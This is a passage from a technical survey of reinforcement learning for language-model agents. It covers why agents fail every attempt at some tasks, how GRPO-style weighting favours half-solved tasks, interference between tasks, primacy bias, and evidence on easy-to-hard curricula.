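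BudgetMix is mainly a way to make agents less dependent on long attempts. It may also recover some signal from mastered tasks, because a tight limit can cause some attempts to fail in a group that would otherwise all pass. On tasks the agent already fails, a tight limit is more likely to hurt than help. The published scores are averages over all tasks, so they don't show whether the agent improved on the hard ones.

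### Five causes of an all-fail group

When an agent fails all eight attempts at a task, the training log shows eight zero rewards whatever the cause. A remedy for one cause can be useless for another, so it is worth finding out why the agent fails.

**Some tasks take too many turns.** The agent may be able to do each step of a task but not all of them in one attempt. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, grouped the household chores in ALFWorld by the length of the shortest solution. A small untrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, solved 5.8% of the chores that need at most four actions, 5.1% of those that need five to seven, and none of the longer ones. After GRPO training, it solved 76.7% of the shortest group, 73.9% of the middle group and 53.5% of the longest. The longer chores may also be harder in other ways, so length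 may not explain the whole gap.

Throughout that training, between 39% and 47% of attempts completed at least one subgoal, such as picking up the right object, and then failed. These attempts earned zero reward, the same as attempts that achieved nothing. Shorter versions of the task or rewards for subgoals suit this case because the agent can already complete some of the steps. When Wang, Yan and colleagues gave credit for subgoals, success on the longest chores rose to 92.9%.

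The number of turns an agent takes is a poor guide to whether length is the problem, because difficulty can itself add turns. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. A better test is to shorten the task without changing the individual steps. *UltraHorizon* (2025) came close to this with a game in which agents run experiments to discover hidden rules. The average score was 34.4 with one rule and 5.62 with five, although the agents could experiment for as long as they liked.

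An agent can fail a task on every attempt because it lacks knowledge the task requires. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) built fifteen tasks for *Ignorance or Incompetence?* that depend on private conventions, such as dividing by 235 rather than 240 in a certain calculation. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 passed 68.0% of its trials when given a few kilobytes of text explaining the conventions. Without that text, but with identical instructions, it failed all 75 trials.

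More attempts would hardly have helped, since nothing in the task reveals the right number. Practice on easier tasks wouldn't have helped either, unless those tasks used the same conventions. The agent has to get that information from its instructions, a document it can look up, or examples it imitates before reinforcement learning begins. Tian and colleagues designed their tasks to be impossible without the text, so the contrast is sharper than it would usually be. But it suggests an easy test, which is to supply the missing facts and see whether the agent starts to succeed. Facts aren't always enough, though. A second agent, based on Qwen3.6-Plus, had the same text and passed only 22.7% of its trials.

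**The agent may nearly always get one early step wrong.** If an agent's accuracy is 95% on nineteen turns of a 20-turn task but 1% on the third, it solves the task about 0.4% of the time, compared with 36% if its accuracy were 95% on every turn. *LEAD* (2026) found this pattern in long reasoning puzzles: one step that a model consistently got wrong made success almost impossible, however competent the model was at the rest. Taking a majority vote over several answers didn't help, because most of them contained the same mistake.

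In reinforcement learning, a hard early step also limits practice on later ones. If everything after the third turn depends on getting that turn right, the agent gets past it in only about one attempt in a hundred, so it hardly ever practises the later steps under the right conditions. Any weakness in those steps stays hidden until the agent has learned the third turn. Shorter tasks will help only if they include that turn. The more direct remedies are to give a hint at the third turn, train on it separately, or start the agent partway through the task.

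**An agent may run out of turns or room for text** while it is on its way to a solution. Repeating some failed tasks with a higher limit can show whether this is happening, and the obvious remedy is to raise the limit. But long attempts take more compute and can slow learning. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) compared limits of 5 and 20 turns for web agents that learned only from their successful attempts. With 5 turns the agent improved quickly and then got worse, while with 20 it improved slowly but did better on the sites that required exploration. One compromise is to raise the limit as training proceeds.

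It is less clear how to treat attempts that still run out before finishing. Giving them zero reward also penalizes any sensible steps they contain. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) therefore counts such attempts in the group's average reward but excludes their text from the update. DeepSWE's developers reported that a similar rule made training their software agent more stable. *SWE-Master* (2026) tried it on another software agent, but rewards declined steadily and training collapsed. The paper attributes the difference to the starting model and the training tasks, since its agent had first learned from many long examples and DeepSWE had not. That explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it separately.

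**The task or its checker may be broken.** Some tasks give zero reward whatever the agent does. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) audited computer-generated web tasks that an automatic check had passed as feasible, and judged 12.4% of them impossible. Repairing the simulated websites reduced this to 2.3%. Other tasks are sound, but the checker rejects correct work. *Veritas* (2026) audited 500 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark graded by a language model. On 47 of them, the grader rejected a correct answer after it was reworded.

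No training method can help when a task is defective, and the only sensible course is to repair or drop it. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) screened a large public collection of terminal tasks and found at least one defect in more than 60% of them. They then let a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, try each remaining task twice and removed those it never solved. With less than 30% of the original collection and an added penalty for getting stuck in loops, training improved their agents' scores about twice as much on one benchmark and 30% more on another.

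Two failures by a strong model don't prove that a task is broken, so this kind of filter probably discarded some tasks that were just very hard. When a task has a known correct solution, running that solution through the checker is a better test.

Broken tasks also make up a larger share of the unsolved tasks as training succeeds. Suppose an agent fails 100 tasks, of which 10 are broken. If it learns to solve 60 of the others, the broken ones make up a quarter of the remaining 40. A training program that gives extra attempts to unsolved tasks will then use a quarter of those attempts on tasks that nobody could solve.

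## Why does training improve partly solved tasks first?

An agent learns nothing from a task it fails on every attempt, but even among tasks it sometimes solves, training favours some over others. Part of the reason is that, with a reward of 0 or 1, the size of the update depends on the solve rate and tends to be largest for tasks the agent solves about half the time. Researchers have tested this explanation on a software agent. Three other causes may contribute: the model stays close to what it learned before reinforcement learning, tasks interfere with one another, or a lopsided mix of tasks teaches a default action. The evidence for these three comes from toy models and single-turn problems, mostly in mathematics.

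### How the update depends on the solve rate

When the reward is 0 or 1, the expected reward on a task is its solve rate p. Training therefore follows ∇p, the change to the model's parameters that raises p fastest. Let π be the probability of a whole attempt, g₊ the average of ∇ log π over successful attempts, and g₋ the average over failed ones.

1. Failures earn nothing and successes occur with probability p, so the policy gradient formula gives ∇p = p g₊.
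2. The probabilities of all possible attempts always add up to 1, so the average of ∇ log π over all attempts is zero: p g₊ + (1 − p) g₋ = 0.
3. Combining the two equations gives ∇p = p(1 − p)(g₊ − g₋).

The difference g₊ − g₋ is the direction that separates successes from failures, and p(1 − p) scales the update in that direction. This factor is largest at p = 1/2 and falls to zero at p = 0, where there are no successes to reinforce, and at p = 1, where there are no failures to compare the successes with.

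Dr. GRPO follows ∇p on average, where p is the success rate on a task, so it weights each task by p(1 − p). GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the weight to √(p(1 − p)). Both weights peak at p = 1/2, but GRPO's falls more slowly as p approaches 0 or 1.

Learning is fastest at a solve rate of one half, so the agent improves faster on the easier tasks if most solve rates are below one half, and on the harder tasks if most are above it. The bias towards easier tasks therefore depends on the task set as well as the algorithm.

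The size of g₊ − g₋ can also differ between tasks. For the earlier agent that gets 95% of its turns right, p(1 − p) is about 39 times larger for a 20-turn task than for a 100-turn task. But a success on the longer task reinforces more correct turns. If one shared parameter controls the accuracy of every turn, g₊ − g₋ is about three times larger for the longer task, so the shorter task still contributes about 12 times as much to the update.

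### Two tasks with solve rates of 50% and 1%

Suppose an agent trains on two tasks, one it solves 50% of the time and one it solves 1% of the time. Each task has a single parameter of its own, the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for the first task and about −4.6 for the second. In this model g₊ − g₋ equals 1, so each task's log-odds rise at a rate equal to its weight.

| Solve rate | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of 8 |
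|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 0.026 |
| Ratio of 50% to 1% | 25 | 5 | 18 |

Under Dr. GRPO, a task solved 50% of the time improves about 25 times faster than one solved 1% of the time, whatever the group size. GRPO's square-root weight cuts this ratio to about 5, but only if the groups are very large. At a solve rate of 1%, every attempt fails in about 92% of groups of eight, and no divisor can give those groups a learning signal. GRPO's ratio is therefore about 18 with groups of eight and about 7 with groups of 64.

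The gap persists for a long time. When Dr. GRPO training has raised the first task from 50% to 90%, the same amount of training will have raised the second from 1% to only 1.15%. With about eight times as much training, the first task reaches 99% and the second reaches 50%. The formula therefore predicts that the hard task will eventually improve, but so late that a run that stops early would leave it almost where it began.

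The delay occurs because the agent has to find successes by trial. If it imitated correct solutions instead, the learning speed in this model would be 1 − p, which is highest for the hardest tasks.

### Shift and stretch in a software agent

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, a study from Meta, tested whether these speeds could predict the course of a real training run. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base on 4,522 software tasks, with up to 128 turns per attempt and groups of eight. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the agent's code passed hidden tests. The researchers summarized how each task's log-odds, ℓ, changed over a period of training as

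ℓ(after) = Λ + ν × ℓ(before) + noise.

Λ is the shift, an improvement that all tasks share. ν is the stretch, which is above 1 if the easier tasks gained more than the harder ones and below 1 if they gained less.

With an illustrative shift of 1.5 and a stretch of 1, a task with a 50% success rate rises to 82%, and one with a 1% success rate rises to 4.3%. With the same shift and a stretch of 1.23, the first task still reaches 82%, but the second reaches only 1.5%, and success rates fall on tasks that began below about 0.15%.

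For Dr. GRPO, the fitted stretch was 1.23, close to the 1.19 that Decugis and colleagues calculated from the agent's solve rates and the p(1 − p) weighting, without adjusting any parameter to match the result. The close agreement is somewhat surprising because the prediction assumes that the size of g₊ − g₋ is similar across tasks.

The stretch also reduces how much extra attempts help. Across many tasks, the share still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly in proportion to k⁻ᵇ, where a larger b means that extra attempts solve more of the remaining tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repair tasks, b fell from 0.39 before training to 0.34 after it. In this approximation, doubling the number of attempts removed about 24% of the unsolved tasks before training and about 21% after it. The theory roughly implies dividing the original b by the stretch, which would have given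 0.32.

A pass@k curve can become flatter without becoming lower. Dr. GRPO also produced the largest shift of the methods the researchers compared on these tasks, and a shift raises pass@k at every k. But its progress on the hardest tasks stalled. Groups increasingly had either no successes or eight, and the share with none stopped falling after about 200 steps, at roughly 24%.

Two alternative weightings that count hard tasks more heavily kept b at 0.37 and 0.39, which is the best evidence that the original weighting causes the stretch.

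### Tasks outside the training set improved too

In the same experiment, the agent's average solve rate rose from 44% to 74% on the tasks it trained on, and from 44% to 77% on SWE-bench Verified tasks it never trained on. When a training task first came up partway through the run, the agent already did as well on it as on tasks it had practised.

If each task improved mainly through its own gradient, the unseen tasks would have stayed near 44%. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from skills that carry over between tasks, so a model with a separate parameter for each task cannot be literally right.

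Decugis and colleagues suggest that tasks of similar difficulty act as one task because the agent often solves them in similar ways. If so, the p(1 − p) weighting favours whole bands of difficulty, and practice on half-solved tasks would mostly help other half-solved tasks, including unseen ones. This would reconcile the transfer with the stretch. However, the accurate prediction of ν is weak support for this explanation because the prediction does not account for transfer.

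Transfer alone doesn't explain why easier tasks gain more. If training raised the earlier agent's accuracy from 95% to 99% on every turn, a 100-turn task would gain more than twice as much in log-odds as a 20-turn task, so the stretch would be below 1. A stretch of 1.23 suggests that what the agent learned helped more on the easier tasks.

### Staying close to the pretrained model

A language model learns a great deal from text before reinforcement learning starts. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that the model then relies too much on this early learning. It improves on problems that suit its existing internal features and makes little progress on problems that require new ones. They call this primacy bias.

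Their first experiment used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They pretrained it on data in which the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest, then trained it with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Pass@k fell when the GRPO data contained mostly common digits or an even mix. With mostly rare digits, pass@k rose at first and then fell as the network forgot the common ones. A network that started from random parameters showed no such decline. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

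This fits primacy bias, but it also fits the p(1 − p) formula. A random network classifies each digit correctly about 10% of the time, while the pretrained network presumably starts much lower on the rare digits. The two networks therefore differ in starting solve rates as well as features, and a low solve rate would slow learning by itself.

Nguyen and colleagues then examined six published language models. For each, they built a linear approximation that treats the model's features as fixed during training. The approximation was close for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, with a divergence of 0.04 to 0.13 between its predictions and the real model's. For the two trained to imitate examples, the divergence was 12.7 and 17.9. Internal features also changed less under reinforcement learning than under imitation training.

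So reinforcement learning seems to change these models only slightly. The comparison isn't controlled, because the six models differed in training data as well as training method. It also doesn't show whether the models make less progress on hard problems because they stay close to their original features.

To test the effect of difficulty more directly, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the 7,500 competition mathematics problems in MATH. They sorted the problems by how often the trained model solved them in 64 attempts, dropped those it never solved, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on each difficulty level. The copies trained on easy problems improved a good deal, while those trained on hard problems improved little, even with more training.

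This result is partly due to how the problems were sorted. A problem counted as hard if the model still did badly on it after the first round of training, so the hard sets consisted of problems that training had already failed to improve much. Sorting by solve rate before training would have been a fairer test.

Hard problems were still more useful for pass@128. After 512 training steps, the scores on three test sets were as follows.

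| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |

Training on hard problems beat training on all problems in every column. It beat the original model in only two columns, and by small margins. The gain on MATH-500 was equal to one problem in 500. Each row comes from a single training run. With a second model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on hard problems again beat training on all problems, but its pass@128 was lower than the original model's on two of the three collections.

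The researchers extended the hard-only training of the Qwen model from 512 to 2,048 steps. Pass@128 kept rising on problems the original model had never solved, but it declined overall, and average accuracy on MATH-500 fell. The model was learning to solve new problems but forgetting enough easier ones to lower its overall pass@128.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that, after ordinary training on mathematics, the model could solve some problems that the original model had never solved in 256 attempts, but could no longer solve a larger number that the original model had. Limiting the updates to problems that the model initially failed raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

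Nguyen and colleagues also found that the gradient was larger on easier sets of problems, and took this as evidence that easy problems dominate training. But p(1 − p) also predicts larger gradients on easier problems whenever most solve rates are below one half. To isolate primacy bias, an experiment would have to compare problems that have equal solve rates but differ in how well they suit the model's existing features. The study's evidence that training only on hard problems causes forgetting is stronger than its evidence that pretrained features cause the delay. All of its language-model experiments used single-turn problems.

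### Interference between tasks

All tasks share the same model, so an update that helps one can hurt another. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, measure this by comparing the gradients of two solve rates. If a small update raises task A's solve rate as fast as possible, task B's solve rate changes in proportion to

∇p(A) · ∇p(B).

The dot is the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. When they point in broadly opposite directions, it is negative, and improving A makes B worse.

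Averaging this product over all the tasks A in the training set gives B's agreement score. Ordinary training follows the average gradient, so if B's score is negative, the agent gets worse at B with each small step, even though the gradient from its successes on B would improve it. Interference can therefore reverse progress on a task, whereas the p(1 − p) weighting alone can only slow it.

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, worked out how the two effects combine in a toy problem. An agent faces two situations, A and B, and has to choose between two actions, one of which is right in A and the other in B. It has a separate parameter for each situation and one shared preference between the actions. The shared preference makes the situations compete, and the log-odds of success in A and B change at these speeds:

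speed of A = 2 p(A)(1 − p(A)) − p(B)(1 − p(B))

speed of B = 2 p(B)(1 − p(B)) − p(A)(1 − p(A))

The agent gets worse in B whenever p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate, is less than half as large for B as for A. If the agent succeeds 50% of the time in A and 1% of the time in B, its log-odds of success rise at a speed of 0.49 in A and fall at 0.23 in B. B's solve rate drops to about 0.07% before it starts to recover, and by then the agent succeeds in A more than 99% of the time. Average performance then barely changes for a long time, because the agent has little room to improve in A and almost no successes to learn from in B.

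Schaul and colleagues could remove these plateaus either by giving each situation its own parameters, which ends the competition, or by training on the correct actions, so that learning no longer depends on the agent's own successes. Long plateaus therefore require both the competition and this dependence. With eight situations, the agent tended to learn a few together and then the rest one at a time, with each plateau longer than the last. Schaul and colleagues warn that some curricula make this worse, because favouring the tasks that have improved most recently gives still more practice to the task that already dominates learning.

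The clearest measurements for language models come from Barakat and colleagues. They computed last-layer gradients on 2,000 MATH problems for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In one comparison, they kept 464 problems that the 8-billion-parameter model solved more than 85% of the time and 86 that it solved less than 10% of the time. The easy problems had positive agreement scores and the hard ones had negative scores.

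The average gradient in this comparison came mostly from easy problems, which outnumbered the hard ones by more than five to one. The comparison also left out all problems with solve rates between 10% and 85%, which have the largest weights in training. It is therefore good evidence that very easy and very hard problems can conflict, but it doesn't show how often half-solved problems hold back hard ones.

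The same researchers found evidence that the conflict matters in practice when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model to maximize pass@8, which gives harder problems more weight. Over five runs, pass@8 rose by an average of 1.65 percentage points, while pass@1 fell by 2.40. For any single problem, raising pass@8 also raises pass@1, so the fall in average pass@1 suggests that training on some problems made the model worse at others.

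Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, examined whether updates on some problems interfere with solving others during ordinary training. Before training, they saved the original model's solutions to mathematics problems. At each update, they measured how the probability of the saved correct solutions changed for problems outside the current batch. The updates increasingly lowered these probabilities as training continued. Average accuracy kept rising, but pass@256 fell below the original model's after about 300 steps. Between pairs of checkpoints, greater interference was associated with larger falls in pass@128.

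A saved solution can become less probable because the model has switched to another correct one, so a lower probability is not always a loss. The correlation with pass@128 makes it more likely that real losses occurred, but does not prove it.

Interference can't fully explain slow progress on hard problems. In the primacy-bias study, the model learned hard problems slowly even when it trained only on them, with no easy problems to interfere. Interference also doesn't seem to dominate in agents, at least on average, since the software agent improved on tasks it had never practised. Its performance on some of the hardest tasks may still have fallen while the average rose. Measuring agreement scores for an agent's tasks at each level of difficulty would settle the question, but the studies that measured interference in language models used only single-turn problems.

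### A default action from an unbalanced mix

Training can also favour some tasks because they are more common. An appendix to *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that carry what they learn from one task to the next, gives a toy model of this problem. An agent sees one of two situations and picks one of two actions. In the first situation, action 1 earns 0.6 and action 2 earns 0.4. In the second, the rewards are reversed. The agent can learn to respond to the situation, but it also has a general preference between the actions that applies in both situations.

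The agent starts by choosing the right action half the time in each situation, so p(1 − p) is the same for both. If the two situations are equally common, the agent develops no general preference for either action and learns to respond to each situation correctly. If the first situation makes up 80% of training, the agent develops a general preference for action 1. Always choosing action 1 gives an average reward of 0.56, compared with 0.50 for choosing at random and 0.60 for choosing correctly every time. The agent can therefore get 60% of the possible improvement over random choice while ignoring the situation.

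In a simulation with this 80–20 mix, the preference for action 1 still overrode the evidence in the second situation after 800,000 updates. Mathematically, the agent must eventually learn to choose correctly in both situations, because its response to the situation can grow without limit. Chen and colleagues added a small penalty on large parameter values to mimic the limited capacity of a real model. With the penalty, the bias became permanent when one situation made up 70% or more of training, while a 60–40 mix did little harm.

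This toy model explains narrow behaviour better than it explains failure on hard tasks. Its two situations are equally easy, and the agent neglects one only because it is rare. Similarly, an agent that sees mostly tasks suited to one tool might come to use that tool everywhere, but the model has only two actions and a single turn, so it can't be used to estimate how strong the effect would be. If rarity is the cause, balancing tasks by solve rate may not help, because a training set can have an even spread of difficulty and still consist mostly of tasks that reward the same routine.

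## Does starting with easy tasks help with hard ones?

There is fairly good evidence that hard tasks become learnable when the training set also contains easier ones, but much weaker evidence that the easier ones should come first. A curriculum is a rule for which tasks the agent trains on at each stage. Researchers usually credit the idea to *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio et al., 2009). The most common form is still easy-to-hard, an obvious remedy when an agent never solves the hard tasks.

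### The argument for easy tasks

The argument has three premises.

1. The agent sometimes succeeds at the easy tasks, so they produce mixed groups and therefore a learning signal.
2. What the agent learns from them is also needed in the hard tasks.
3. Learning it raises the solve rate on the hard tasks far enough above zero for them to produce mixed groups of their own.

Suppose that easy tasks take 3 turns and hard ones take 10, that one wrong turn ruins an attempt, and that the agent gets 60% of turns right on both. It solves an easy task 22% of the time and a hard one 0.6% of the time. With eight attempts per group, 86% of groups on easy tasks contain both successes and failures, but only 5% of groups on hard tasks do. If practice on easy tasks raises the agent's accuracy to 85% per turn, its solve rate on hard tasks rises to 20%. About 83% of groups on hard tasks then contain both successes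 and failures, although the agent has not yet trained on any hard tasks.

Starting with easy tasks doesn't help if even those are beyond the model's reach. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a run on a task far too hard for the starting model, in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for all 156 steps. Tasks can also be too easy to help, because the model learns as little from a group of attempts that all pass as from a group that all fail.

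The second premise fails if a shortcut solves the easy tasks but not the hard ones, or if the hard tasks depend on facts that the easy ones never involve. The third can fail even when the tasks have a lot in common, if the hard ones include a step that is missing from the easy ones and that the agent nearly always gets wrong.

The easy tasks don't have to come first for any of this, since a random mixture can satisfy all three premises. Putting them first saves compute, because attempts at hard tasks are wasted while those tasks give no reward. If the hard tasks start to give reward after 200 steps of a 1,000-step run, an even mixture wastes half the attempts in those 200 steps, or a tenth of all attempts in the run. The saving is larger for agents whose hard tasks take more turns.

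### A task that gave no reward until easier ones joined it

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested the argument on a puzzle with adjustable difficulty. The model reads a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, which has several branches running out from a centre, and must write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved the version with ten branches of ten nodes, so its reward stayed at zero under Dr. GRPO and under three methods designed to learn more from sparse rewards.

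The same Dr. GRPO algorithm worked when the researchers made half of the training puzzles smaller, with five branches of five nodes, and the model's accuracy on the large puzzles reached about 85%. Another copy trained only on the small puzzles still solved about 65% of the large ones. At that solve rate, about 88% of groups of five answers (the group size used here) would contain both correct and incorrect ones, so the model could have started learning from the large puzzles.

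Two other kinds of easy puzzle did not help. When the easy half had two branches of five nodes, the model often explored only two branches before answering, which fails on graphs with ten. When it had five branches of two nodes, the model learned to look up the answer directly in the list and showed no sign of backtracking on larger graphs. In both runs the training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half.

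In a less tidy setting, it would be hard to predict which easy tasks are useful. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every difficulty available. An equal mixture of all four kinds of puzzle also worked, and the training reward rose to 1. The shortcuts therefore did no lasting harm once the mixture included the five-by-five puzzles.

Their explanation is that the useful puzzles teach whole routines, such as following a branch to its end and then going back to try another. The model can then find a solution by combining a few routines, which is far more likely than finding the right sequence of tokens by chance. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The experiment used one small model and a single-turn puzzle that needs no outside knowledge. It supports adding easier tasks but did not test whether their order matters, because the easy and hard puzzles appeared together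 throughout.

### Five environments and five training plans

Xi and colleagues, whose TextCraft results earlier showed difficulty changing with training, ran the broadest test of task order in agents. They used GRPO to train two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in five environments: online shopping (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld) and moving around a grid world (BabyAI). They used the larger model's initial scores to sort tasks into easy and hard sets of similar size.

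They then compared five plans: easy tasks only, hard tasks only, a mixture, easy tasks then hard ones, and hard tasks then easy ones. The table gives the average score, in percent, on hard test tasks.

| Environment and model | Untrained | Easy only | Hard only | Mixed | Easy, then hard | Hard, then easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, 3B | 10.6 | 75.3 | 84.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 82.4 |
| SearchQA, 3B | 6.5 | 16.9 | 19.4 | 22.1 | 19.8 | 18.7 |
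| TextCraft, 3B | 2.3 | 49.4 | 42.2 | 47.4 | 52.9 | 40.1 |
| ALFWorld, 3B | 8.0 | 82.0 | 92.9 | 89.8 | 93.4 | 92.3 |
| BabyAI, 3B | 48.0 | 79.0 | 77.3 | 77.5 | 82.2 | 80.4 |
| WebShop, 7B | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 81.9 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| SearchQA, 7B | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 26.6 | 25.5 | 21.5 |
| TextCraft, 7B | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 52.3* | 64.0 | 57.0 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 97.2* | 92.6 | 88.5 |
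| BabyAI, 7B | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 74.5* | 82.9 | 78.2 |

The three figures with an asterisk don't fit the paper's totals. In ALFWorld, for example, the mixed plan scores 97.7% on easy tasks and 97.2% on hard ones but 92.0% overall, which is impossible. The totals also appear elsewhere in the paper, so the error is probably in the breakdown.

Skills transferred well between difficulty levels. Training the larger model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. Much of this gain may have come from learning how the environment works. In BabyAI, training on easy tasks cut the smaller agent's average attempt from 10.8 turns to 4.2. WebShop is also a favourable case because it gives partial rewards and the model's score on the hard tasks started well above zero.

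Transfer was much weaker between environments. Training in one environment raised the average score in the other four by 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger. But the larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.6% to 10.3% after training in BabyAI, which gives the agent a list of available actions. Xi and colleagues attribute the fall to the agent's reliance on that list.

They also conclude that training on easy tasks and then on hard ones gives the best results "in most cases", but their figures support a weaker claim. On all test tasks together, easy-then-hard training came first in five of the ten cases, the mixture in two, hard-only training in two and easy-only training in one. Averaged over the ten cases, the overall scores were 78.3% for easy-then-hard, 77.6% for the mixture, 76.7% for hard-only, 76.3% for hard-then-easy and 74.5% for easy-only.

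Starting with easy tasks looks better when compared with the reverse order. On hard tasks, easy-then-hard beat hard-then-easy in nine of the ten cases, by an average of 3.8 points. Some of that gain may come from practising the hard tasks last, but doing so apparently didn't hurt performance on the easy tasks, where the two orders averaged 93.2% and 92.7%. So if the tasks come in two blocks, the easy block should probably go first, though this comparison doesn't show that blocks are better than a mixture.

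In WebShop, the larger model scored 77.5% on hard tasks after easy-then-hard training, no better than after easy-only training and about four points lower than after training on hard tasks only or on the mixture. In SearchQA, the mixture gave the best results on hard tasks for the smaller model, and hard-only training did for the larger one.

The smaller model in TextCraft comes closest to the situation the argument describes, since it scored only 2.3% on hard tasks and the reward was all or nothing. Training only on easy tasks improved its performance on hard tasks more than training only on hard tasks did (49.4% against 42.2%), and training on easy tasks and then hard ones improved it even more. But the same model also started low on ALFWorld's hard chores, at 8.0%, and there training only on hard chores beat training only on easy ones by 11 points.

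These comparisons are noisy. TextCraft has 43 hard test tasks and BabyAI has 38, so the standard error of a score could be as high as 8 points if the agent either always or never solves each task. The paper also doesn't state how many updates each plan used. If the two-stage plans used more updates, that could explain some of their lead over training on a single difficulty level.

Xi and colleagues found a larger effect of order when they trained the 7-billion-parameter model in two environments in turn. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave higher scores than the reverse order in two environments the model had not trained in, by 15.6 points in TextCraft and 10.0 in ALFWorld. They interpret this as an easy-to-hard effect, because BabyAI gives more detailed feedback. However, in WebShop, the third unseen environment, the reverse order scored 10.7 points higher. When training covered all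 five environments in turn, the order made little difference to the final scores.

### The case for hard examples

In eight of the ten cases above, hard-only training beat easy-only training on hard tasks. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) argue in *Hard Examples Are All You Need* that a developer who can use only a tenth of the available problems should choose the hardest.

They estimated each problem's solve rate from five or ten attempts by the untrained model, then trained separate copies on the easiest, middle, hardest or a random tenth of the problems, with the same number of updates for each. The table shows the results for two models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Gains are in percentage points of test accuracy, and the mixed-group columns give the share of training steps with a mixed group.

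| Training problems | Qwen3-4B: gain | Qwen3-4B: mixed groups | Llama-3.1-8B: gain | Llama-3.1-8B: mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 3.5 | 3.7% | 36.5 | 20.9% |
| Middle | 26.7 | 24.5% | 39.4 | 42.0% |
| Hardest | 34.2 | 34.1% | 40.3 | 55.2% |
| Random | 29.5 | 19.0% | 39.4 | 39.3% |

Training on the hardest tenth of the problems also gave the largest gains for two other models on GSM8K. Pikus and colleagues found the same for all three models they trained on a second task, tracking objects as they change places. On that task, Qwen3-4B gained 13.6 points after training on the hardest problems and lost 1.6 points after training on a random selection.

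This result conflicts with easy-first training less than the paper's title suggests. Qwen3-4B already solved the easiest problems nearly every time, so the argument's first premise did not hold. The hardest problems still gave mixed groups about a third of the time, though an agent's hard tasks often give fewer. Llama-3.1-8B was weaker on these problems, and even the easiest tenth gave it a useful number of mixed groups. For that model, the hardest tenth beat a random selection by only one point. Across models and selections, the share of mixed groups accounted for about two thirds of the variation in gains. A better rule would be to choose problems that give mixed groups, whether or not people consider them hard.

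Pikus and colleagues also report that Qwen3-4B improved on AIME, a much harder competition, only when trained on the hardest problems. Its pass@8 rose from 33.3% to 40.0%, but that is a difference of one question out of 15. Training only on hard problems can also make a model forget how to solve easier ones, as happened in the primacy-bias experiments.

### Random order

Most of these comparisons change which problems the model sees as well as their order. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of order by giving every schedule the same range of problems and the same number of updates. The study trained six models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on two kinds of arithmetic word problem and on puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. The schedules included random order, easy to hard, hard to easy, and variants that widened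 or shifted the range of difficulty. Training covered only the lower difficulty levels, and the main test was on higher ones.

No schedule had a consistent advantage. Llama-3.2-1B trained on word problems that need one to five steps. Its accuracy on ten-step problems rose from 5% to 60% with random order and to 63% with easy-to-hard order. On problems with eleven or more steps, accuracy rose from 3% to 27% with random order and to 28% with easy-to-hard. For a second kind of word problem, which requires adding up many parts, the model trained on problems with up to ten parts. On those with sixteen or more parts, accuracy rose from zero to 53% with random order and to 52% with easy-to-hard.

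So practice on easier problems helped greatly with harder ones that the model had almost never solved, but the order of practice made no visible difference. This is consistent with the three premises, because random order also includes easy problems from the start. Mordig and colleagues note that a curriculum might still speed up learning without changing the final result. Their problems were synthetic and single-turn, so a wasted attempt used much less computation than an agent's failed attempt over dozens of turns would.

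### Stepping stones built for each hard problem

Easy tasks from an ordinary collection may have little to do with the hard ones. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore had gpt-oss-120b write a medium and an easy version of each hard programming problem. In one chain, the easy problem is to find the angle between two compass bearings, the medium one is to find the smallest sector that covers a list of bearings, and the hard one is to find that sector at every point of a map.

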